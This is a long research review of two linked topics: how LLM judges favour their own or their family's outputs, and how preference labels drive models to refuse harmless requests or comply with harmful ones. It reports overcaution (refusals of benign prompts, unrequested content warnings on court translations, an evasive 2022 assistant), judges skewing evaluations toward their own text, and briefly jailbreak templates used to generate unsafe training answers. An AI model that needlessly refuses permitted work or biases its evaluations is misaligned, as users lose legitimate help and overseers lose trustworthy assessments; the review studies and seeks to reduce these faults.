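Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries. Each judge saw every pair of summaries in both orders, and the researchers averaged its confidence across the two. If two judges agree on quality, the scores they give their own summaries against the other's add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries 70% against GPT-3.5's (an invented number), GPT-3.5 would give its own 30%. In the study, the total was more than 100% for every pair of judges, so at least one judge in each pair was leaning towards its own summaries.

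Human votes offer another standard. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used early Arena contests that included one of the judge's own answers and defined

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people did) − P(judge picks the rival, given that people did).

As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 contests (94.5%) where they preferred GPT-4's own answer, and in 118 of the 278 (42.5%) where they preferred the rival's. Its bias toward its own answers is the difference between these rates, 0.52, the largest among eight judges.

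This measure doesn't fully separate self-preference from answer quality. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 contests out of 100, and people pick the better answer 90% of the time. They choose GPT-4 in 82 contests and the rival in 18, but half of those 18 choices are mistakes. A perfect judge with no self-preference would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4 but only 9 of the 18 for the rival. The measure would still give it a "bias" of 0.49. In the actual contests, people chose GPT-4 88% of the time, so much of the 0.52 could come from the quality of its answers.

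*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own text, so the study measures preference for a family. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers, where a win counts as 1, a tie as half and a loss as 0.

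| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

(The Llama difference reflects rounding.) The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, ignores differences in answer quality. Yi wrote the weakest answers, and the other judges marked them down. Yi's judge gave them about as much support as it gave the other families' answers, so this method makes it look unbiased. Qwen looks twice as biased as it is because it wrote the strongest answers.

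Two people rated some of the pairs without knowing who wrote the answers. On the 248 pairs where they agreed and all four judges had verdicts, adding the human verdict to the regression changed the family effect only from 0.37 to 0.38 on the log-odds scale. Human-rated quality therefore doesn't explain the effect, though the two people agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they rated.

The true family preference may be larger than the table shows. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55% of the verdicts, and Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie, which hides any such preference in those pairs.

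### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

A judge could favour its own writing because it recognises it. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using only 500 articles, accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them.

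They also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between recognising their own text and preferring it. This suggests the link isn't specific to one kind of training, but it doesn't show that recognition causes preference. Training for recognition made the models more confident in their pairwise choices generally. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own text when asked which text it wrote and which was better, extra confidence alone would raise both scores.

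Swapping the labels tests the causal claim more directly. When the researchers labelled the summaries with the model names reversed, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as theirs on one of the two news datasets. The labels made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation, because it doesn't require the judge to identify the writer. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

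perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token).

Wataoka and colleagues grouped Arena contests by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the judges they could test favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and for most it made little difference whether the judge had written that answer. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test excludes the judge with the largest measured bias.

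The 2026 results suggest that familiarity explains much of the preference but not all. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the average log-probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for text from the judge's own family and 4 for text from other families. Adding this difference to the regression shrank the family effect by 61%. The researchers describe the reduction as an association, because predictable text may have other qualities that the judge prefers. Embedding similarity predicted nothing, so although it works for prompts, it can't be used to measure familiarity.

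*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity fully explains self-preference by looking only at the quarter of answers each judge found most predictable. If it did, self-preference should vanish among these answers. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, it was still 1.48 on coding problems, though only 1.03 on health questions. The coding figure rose to 1.88 for answers the judge recognised as its own. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that post-training made two small model families write more predictable stories but barely increased their preference for such stories as judges.

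Two models can also resemble each other in what they get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this on multiple-choice questions as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The similarity score corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models agree 70% of the time and chance predicts 50%, their similarity is 0.4. Without the correction, any two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right.

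Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. With accuracy held fixed, all nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

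This can happen even if the judge has no preference for familiar writing. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any other model, however it is worded. Goel and colleagues found that the errors of more capable models overlap more.

### Typical text and human annotators

People may favour predictable text too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write a rater's reward as

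reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability under a base model + noise.

If α is positive, raters favor more typical text even when it is no more useful. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs in HelpSteer, an earlier collection of human ratings, in which both answers had the same correctness score. A logistic regression used the difference in the answers' average log-probability per token to predict which one got the higher helpfulness score. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

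An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival therefore has a 59% or 60% chance of getting the higher score. The paper's larger figure, a gain of 17 to 19 points, is the difference between an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival and an answer one standard deviation more typical.

Two equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. A clear, well-organised explanation may be easier to predict than a muddled one, and readers have good reason to prefer it. The regression on matched pairs also has no term for length or formatting, so α may include some of their effects.

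Zhang and colleagues checked four more datasets, where the preferred answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs. They didn't hold correctness fixed in this check, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so the result is weaker evidence about people's preferences.

The bias matters because training can amplify it. A common training objective maximises reward while penalising drift from the base model, with a weight β on the penalty. Under the reward equation above, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

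(base model's probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness / β).

If two jokes are equally good, the base model produces them 60% and 40% of the time, and α equals β, then the exponent is 2. The probabilities become proportional to 0.36 and 0.16, or 69% and 31%. The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Real training won't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

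### When the measures disagree about a refusal

Suppose a developer changes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to "I can't help with removing a padlock, but a locksmith can." The new refusal is closer to the prompt, which Pasch's results suggest should help slightly with voters. It is also less like a rival's stock refusal, which should make a tie less likely. If the judge refuses in stock phrases, as GPT-4o usually did, it may favour the new version less because the wording is less familiar. With an LLM judge, the change could therefore help or hurt overall.

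Familiarity might also contribute to moderation bias, since judges have presumably learned to write ethical refusals themselves. But they have also learned to write technical refusals, and GPT-4o rated those no more favorably than people did. Familiarity could explain the gap only if it were much stronger for ethical refusals than for technical ones. Researchers could check this for Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, by adding the perplexity of each answer to the regression.

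Disclaimers raise the same difficulty. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 said it couldn't see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues present this as a typical case of self-preference, but GPT-4 may have favored the disclaimer and would perhaps have chosen it from any model. Showing GPT-4 the same disclaimer in front of GPT-3.5's list would test which explanation is right.

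## How can preference labels make a model refuse too much or too little?

The training data records which answer a rater picked, but not why. Training on thousands of these picks gives a model general habits, which can extend to requests that no rater saw. Labels that favour refusing harmful requests can make a model refuse harmless ones too, while labels from people who dislike refusals can make it help with harmful ones. Good evidence supports both effects, but the claim that lenient LLM judges train models to refuse more rests mostly on inference.

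### From a label to a habit

Suppose a labeller prefers a refusal to a full answer. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the developer computes the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss, which is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Each adjustment raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the largest adjustments come from pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. When labellers disagree about the same kind of pair, the loss is lowest if σ(the refusal's lead) equals the share who chose the refusal. If 70% chose it, the lead settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

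In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from its starting point. If the only options are refusing and answering, the best compromise between score and penalty is

new odds of refusing = old odds × e^(refusal's lead / β).

Suppose a model refuses a prompt 5% of the time, the refusal scores 1 point higher than the answer, and β is 0.25 (all invented values). Training then raises the odds of refusing from 1:19 to about 2.9:1, so the model refuses 74% of the time.

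Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labelled pairs with the loss

−log σ(β × [log(p_chosen / q_chosen) − log(p_rejected / q_rejected)]),

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer and q is the probability before training. To reduce this loss, the model has to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A label that favours a refusal therefore pushes in the same direction under both methods.

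### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

A hypothetical reward model depends on only three words in the prompt: "padlock", "shed" and "noticing". The refusal's score minus the full answer's score is a baseline plus a weight for each of these words that appears. The training data has two pairs. The labeller chose the refusal on the prompt about removing the neighbour's padlock without anyone noticing, and the full answer on a prompt about boiling an egg.

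Suppose training stops when the refusal leads by 3 on the first prompt and trails by 3 on the second. The egg prompt has none of the three words, so the baseline must be −3, and the three words together must add 6. They always appear together in the data, so if they start with equal weights, they each end with a weight of 2. The owner who has lost the key to their shed uses "padlock" and "shed", so the refusal leads by −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, although no labeller preferred a refusal to a harmless request.

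| Prompt | Refusal's lead, trained on two pairs | Refusal's lead after adding the owner's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's shed | +3 | +3 |
| Boiling an egg | −3 | −3 |
| Owner's own shed | +1 | −3 |

The last column adds a third pair, in which the labeller chose the full answer for the owner. "Padlock" and "shed" must now add 0, and "noticing" must add all 6. Without a harmless request that resembled the harmful one, the data did not show which words mattered.

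Real models behave similarly. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of prompts from a training set. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about retrieving the documents "legally and securely". They then trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 on the harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. Its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites rose from 4% to 100%. With ordinary instructions and answers mixed into the training, the model refused 71% of the rewrites and 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.

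Shared wording can't fully explain the refusals, though. In another run, with about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training data, the model refused 96% of school maths problems and 99% of database questions, which have little in common with questions about burglary. In terms of the padlock example, training seems to have raised the baseline tendency to refuse as well as the weights on particular words.

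Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a milder result in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. The models then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. The two rates rose together during training.

Their explanation is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's output on another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two outputs depend on the model's parameters. By this measure, toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes were close at the start, and training did not separate them. One such pair is "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" and "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?"

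The wording of refusals in the training data can also make a model refuse too much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock statement of refusal from the reasons that follow it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers without comparing them to rejected ones. Preference training adjusts the same parameters and should also affect similar prompts, but the size of the effect may differ.

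### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Preference labels made one early chat assistant over-cautious. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes versions that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The paper traces this to the way Anthropic collected its labels. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the *more harmful* of two, because the researchers wanted to explore the model's weaknesses. Training then treated the less harmful answer as the better one. Replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. The model could learn from these labels what to avoid but, beyond the first exchange, not what a thoughtful response to a harmful request would look like.

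A separate set of labels rewarded helpfulness. Reward models trained on only one of the two sets did significantly worse than chance on the other. Scoring below chance means the reward model had learned a consistent preference that was wrong for the other set, such as always favouring the answer that does more of what the user asked. The paper suggests that a reward model trained on both sets may first classify a prompt by which set it resembles, then score the answers accordingly. If so, the answers to an innocent prompt that resembles the harmful set would be scored as if the prompt were harmful.

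Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For their new comparisons, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the old labels fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which crowdworkers had probably rewarded under the old instructions and penalised under the new ones.

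### What seven datasets reward

Developers often train on a mixture of preference datasets, which can reward opposite behaviour. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (ICLR 2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to identify what a dataset rewards without deciding in advance what to look for.

The method converts both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from a list of 32 numbers, of which only about four are non-zero for each pair. Because so few are non-zero, each number tends to represent one recurring difference, such as extra formatting or a refusal.

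GPT-5 describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs with a high value for one of the numbers. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate with the number. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
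|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer rather than a refusal or a brief acknowledgement | +44 points |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points |

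Arena, PRISM and Tulu 3 push a model towards answering, while the two safety-focused datasets push it towards refusing harmful requests. HH-RLHF also has a 14-point penalty for answers that express uncertainty or deflect, so it doesn't favour evasion on every prompt. Mixing these datasets gives the model contradictory training signals wherever their prompts overlap.

The other two datasets are Reddit comments and Community Alignment, for which one model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote four answers to each prompt. Neither produced a feature for refusing harmful requests. A model can't learn a preference about refusals from labels if the answers in a pair rarely differ in whether they refuse.

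The estimated Arena penalty is close to the one Pasch found in older votes, and the newer data includes models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The match is only rough because the refusal feature is present in 16% of Arena pairs, but only 8.8% contain an explicit refusal, so it must also cover other kinds of unhelpful answer. Movva and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, but add that a model can learn from a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices.

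The features also explain some datasets much better than others. When used to predict choices, they achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The list therefore misses much of what Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded.

### When voters choose the toxic answer

In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer usually declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that fulfilled it. They also still preferred sexual content when Movva and colleagues left out every pair with an explicit refusal, so that preference wasn't just a dislike of refusals.

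They call these votes misaligned, but some of their examples are debatable. In one, a model refuses to write an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and many readers would call that an over-refusal.

To test how such votes affect a reward model, the researchers trained one on the Arena data and measured its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores on other abilities, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

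This is good evidence that a small number of labels can make a reward model favour unsafe answers. But the corrected model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers didn't use it to train a chat model. The single safety score also doesn't show whether the reward model had started to favour refusals of requests for harmless fiction.

The same 1,000 reversals had a large effect on Arena-style rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who trains a model to rank higher in the ordinary ranking therefore has some incentive to make it refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often.

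### How much models over-refuse now

Two benchmarks are common in this research. XSTest has 250 hand-written prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, along with matching unsafe ones. When asked one of the harmless prompts, "How do I kill a Python process?", Llama 2 replied that it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process". OR-Bench has more than 80,000 harmless prompts that an automatic pipeline wrote to resemble unsafe ones, including a harder subset that models were still refusing.

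*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit from May 2026, covers 7.1 million answers from 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Half of the models in its results refused fewer than 3% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, but refusal rates ranged from 0.04% to 40.7%. The table shows some of these models.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts, OR-Bench | Refused harmless prompts, XSTest | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts, OR-Bench |
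|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |

Refusing too much and refusing too little are separate problems. Airavata, a model developed for India, does both, while Qwen 2.5 7B does little of either. Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. The audit's two LLM judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were unsafe, so noise in the unsafe-answer rates could hide a real relationship.

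The audit concludes that refusal behaviour is stable within model families, and infers from this that training after the initial text-prediction stage matters more than a model's size or design. The Llama results don't fit the claim of stability well. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11% in Llama 3 8B to under 4% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size. Changes in the training data could explain the drop, but the audit didn't observe how any of the models were trained.

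It also includes no proprietary models and no models from 2026. Newer results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Lyu and Rahmani (October 2026) reported in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that, before they trained it, their model refused 45% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, from June 2026, tests how five open-weight models summarise or translate 100 passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Most of the passages describe sexual offences or the abuse of minors. The researchers used 5,200 prompts in four languages and ran each prompt three times.

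| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a disclaimer to a summary | Added a disclaimer to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever refused the harmless prompts in XSTest or OR-Bench, yet it refused about 7% of these translation requests. A low refusal rate on the standard benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will handle disturbing but legitimate material. Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it attached a content warning to a quarter of its translations, which a count of refusals alone would miss. Such a warning is a fault in a court document, because the translation should contain only what the original does.

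Refusals also varied by target language, with Llama refusing 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% into German. The researchers suggest that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. That would fit the padlock example, in which a model's behaviour depends on which prompts the labels happened to cover.

Preference labels are one of several causes of refusals in finished products. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a system prompt can make a model more cautious, and that a separate filter may intercept a request before it reaches the model. Lambert also reports that refusals have become less prominent over time.

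### Do lenient judges train models that refuse more?

LLM judges from 2024 treated ethical refusals more leniently than Arena voters did. One argument is that if developers use such judges to label training data, the trained models will refuse more. Those models may then serve as judges and favour refusals even more strongly, creating a feedback loop.

A judge can be more lenient toward refusals than voters are and still prefer other answers, so training on its labels can reduce refusals. With ties left out, ethical refusals won 38% of their contests when GPT-4o judged and 14% when people did. A reward model that reproduced these shares would score refusals 0.49 lower than other answers with the judge's labels and 1.82 lower with the voters'. With β at 0.25, a model that started out refusing half the time would refuse 12% of the time after training on the judge's labels and less than 0.1%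 of the time after training on the voters'.

A judge could still produce these averages while strongly favouring refusals on harmful prompts and disliking them elsewhere. The preference for refusals could then spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

There is some direct evidence that preference labels affect a model's behaviour. Lyu and Rahmani trained a model with DPO twice on the same 465 pairs of answers, using a different set of labels each time. For both sets, a language model described the prompts and answers, and fixed rules turned its descriptions into labels. For one set, the labelling model interpreted each prompt once and used that interpretation for every answer, while for the other it interpreted the prompt afresh with each answer.

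The shared readings lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones by 3 percentage points, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Only the labels differed, so they must have caused the change, although Lyu and Rahmani describe the comparison as exploratory.

Lyu and Rahmani also trained the model on labels from an LLM judge. That is closer to the feedback-loop claim, but they warn against treating it as a general comparison, because their rule-based system had selected the pairs. The experiment also has no version trained on human votes, so it can't show whether a judge's labels lead to more refusals than people's labels do. The reward-model scores from Zheng, Hu and colleagues can't show this either, because the researchers didn't train a model on them.

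Labels from Anthropic's human crowdworkers produced an evasive assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, a language model instead supplied 182,831 harmlessness labels by choosing between answers according to written principles. Bai and colleagues found that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections to a harmful request.

This shows that AI labels need not produce evasive models, although it wasn't a clean comparison with human labels because the new assistant had also been trained on revisions of its own harmful answers before reinforcement learning began. Too much training with the AI labels also made the assistant respond harshly to harmful prompts or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

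The final step, in which a trained model becomes the next judge, is an inference. No published study appears to have measured refusals over several rounds of judging and training. The decline in over-refusal that Lambert describes suggests that any such loop hasn't been the main influence so far, but developers were also working to reduce refusals then, which could have hidden its effect.

### Refusals and the choice of model

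Developers who set a refusal policy also have to consider which other models their users might switch to. Kireyev and Vitorino modeled Arena votes and found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but refused more often. Weaker open-source models could therefore compete for users who send risky prompts.

Requiring every model to follow the same refusal rules would remove that advantage and could concentrate the market among the proprietary developers. These market shares are predictions from a statistical model. Arena visitors don't choose which models answer, so the data doesn't show anyone switching services after a refusal.

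If people switch models, the preference data will change too. A strict model would receive fewer risky prompts from its users, and a permissive one would receive more, from people who tend to reward compliance. Each developer would then have less evidence that its policy was wrong.

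## Which changes to labels and rewards reduce over-refusal?

Developers can try to reduce over-refusal by changing which answers are labelled as better, what the training answers contain, or what the reward measures. In published tests, all three reduced over-refusal, mostly with slightly worse handling of harmful prompts, but the tests used different models, prompts and ways of counting refusals. The largest measured reduction came from deleting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" from the training answers.

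### Labels from written rules

Lyu and Rahmani's Symbolic Preference Labeling splits the judgement of a pair into small recorded steps. Llama 3.3 70B answers ten questions about the prompt and the answer, and fixed rules turn its replies into a label. An LLM judge that labels a pair directly keeps no separate record of whether it rated the request as dangerous or the answer as useful.

Six of the questions are about the prompt. Llama classifies the prompt's topic as benign, out of scope or one of eight sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and illegal activity. It then records whether the prompt mentions study or research, a specific piece of history, or a work of fiction, and whether it asks for a method or for step-by-step instructions. Llama also records whether the answer is mainly a refusal, gives substantive information, includes caveats, or points to help such as a crisis line.

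A request is "framed" if it mentions study, history or fiction, and "operational" if it asks for a method or steps. Eight rules assign each answer one of five verdicts, and the answer with the higher-ranked verdict is the preferred one in the pair.

| Rank | Verdict | When the rules assign it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Helpful compliance | A substantive answer on a benign topic, or to a framed, non-operational request on a sensitive one |
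| 3 | Justified refusal | A refusal of an operational request on a sensitive topic, or a refusal about self-harm that points to help (unless the request is framed and non-operational) |
| 2 | Partial compliance | An answer that neither refuses nor gives substantive information |
| 1 | Unjustified refusal | A refusal on a benign topic, or of a framed, non-operational request on a sensitive one |
| 0 | Harmful compliance | A substantive answer to an operational request on a sensitive topic |

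A pair gets no label if either answer fits no rule or if both answers get the same verdict. No rule uses the note about caveats, so adding a disclaimer doesn't change a label.

In one training pair, the prompt asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers, a topic Llama labels benign. One answer discusses the examples and counts as helpful compliance (rank 4). The other declines to analyse legal advertising and counts as an unjustified refusal (rank 1), so the first answer wins. Llama also labels the framing historical, but framing doesn't affect the ranking when the topic is benign.

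A wrong topic can do more damage. If Llama labels the owner's question about the shed padlock benign, the full answer beats the refusal. But Llama is instructed to label a prompt's subject, not its safety, so it might classify a question about defeating a lock as illegal activity. Because the owner wants a method, the refusal would then count as justified and the full answer as harmful, and training on that label would teach a model to over-refuse. When Lyu and Rahmani changed the topic from benign to sensitive in 282 of their pairs, 133 labels reversed and 53 disappeared.

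The researchers trained Gemma 4 12B on the labelled pairs with DPO five times, using a different random seed each time. They tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts.

| Labels used in training | Refused harmless prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Rules, 465 pairs | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Rules, 443 pairs | 40.47% | 85.01% |
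| LLM judge, same 443 pairs | 45.58% | 84.76% |

After training on rule-based labels for all 465 pairs, the model refused about 58 fewer harmless prompts and 7 fewer toxic ones. The same Llama model also served as a judge, labeling pairs directly from the rules in plain English. After training on the judge's labels, the model refused harmless prompts about as often as before. When training used only the 443 pairs that both methods could label, the model refused harmless prompts 5.1 points less often with the rule-based labels than with the judge's, with no clear difference on toxic prompts.

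The rules achieved this even though they rewarded answers less often than the judge's labels did. Going by the verdicts, an answer beat a refusal in 420 of the 443 pairs under the judge's labels, but in only 359 under the rules, which favoured the refusal in the other 84. One guess is that a model learns better where the boundary lies from labels that reward refusing some requests and answering others than from labels that almost always reward answering. Because of how the pairs were selected, the result may not hold for rules and judges in general.

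Llama's labels for the prompts were also imperfect. Six people labelled 200 prompts, and Llama matched their most common choice of topic 79% of the time. It labelled 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when most raters did not, and it gave that label to every prompt that most raters did. Llama refused to label eight prompts, all harmful requests about self-harm. The study did not check Llama's labels for the answers against human labels.

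### Pairs in which the refusal loses

In the earlier padlock example, adding one harmless request with the full answer labelled as preferred stopped the model from favouring a refusal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model released that December, describes a way to produce many such pairs.

For a safe prompt, the winner is an ordinary answer that a safety classifier accepts. The loser is a refusal, which NVIDIA gets by putting the same prompt into a template that makes the model refuse. For a harmful prompt, the winner is a safe response, such as a refusal that mentions a helpline. The loser is an unsafe answer, which NVIDIA gets by using a jailbreak template or by prompting a model directly and keeping what the classifier flags. Five open models write the candidates, and NVIDIA randomly picks one winner and one loser per prompt.

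NVIDIA combined these pairs with human preferences, including Arena votes, to train a reward model that writes a comparison of two answers before scoring them. Since Arena voters often reward answers to toxic requests, the safety pairs probably also partly correct that tendency. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this mixture.

NVIDIA's final benchmark table covers maths, coding, tool use and chat but not refusals, so it doesn't show how the pairs affect responses to harmless or harmful prompts. The pairs could also fail if the templates produce refusals with similar wording, because the reward model may learn to penalize that wording and fail to penalize needless refusals phrased differently.

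Rewarding short answers could also work against these changes. NVIDIA's training samples 16 responses to each prompt and adds a bonus for short ones. The shortest answer gets half a point more than the longest, and the shortest reasoning gets another half point, on top of a base score that runs roughly from 1 to 5. Refusals are usually short, so the reward model may have to score a needless refusal as much as one point lower to cancel the bonus.

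### Training answers without the stock refusal

The wording of the winning answers also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 answers to harmful requests. It varied only the answers to harmful requests, which normally begin with a stock refusal and then give reasons. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests after each kind of training.

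| Content of the safety answers | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
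| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Deleting the stock refusal from the training answers raised compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Replacing it with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusing, lost most of that gain. Over-refusal therefore seems to come largely from starting every safety answer with the same words. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a prompt contains a word like "kill", and the rest of the refusal follows. If the training answer instead begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to use the content of the request to produce even the first word.

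The researchers tested this by adding the stock refusal only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. The effect wasn't always limited to the chosen word. Compliance with harmless "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when the researchers had chosen a different word. Each figure comes from only 50 questions.

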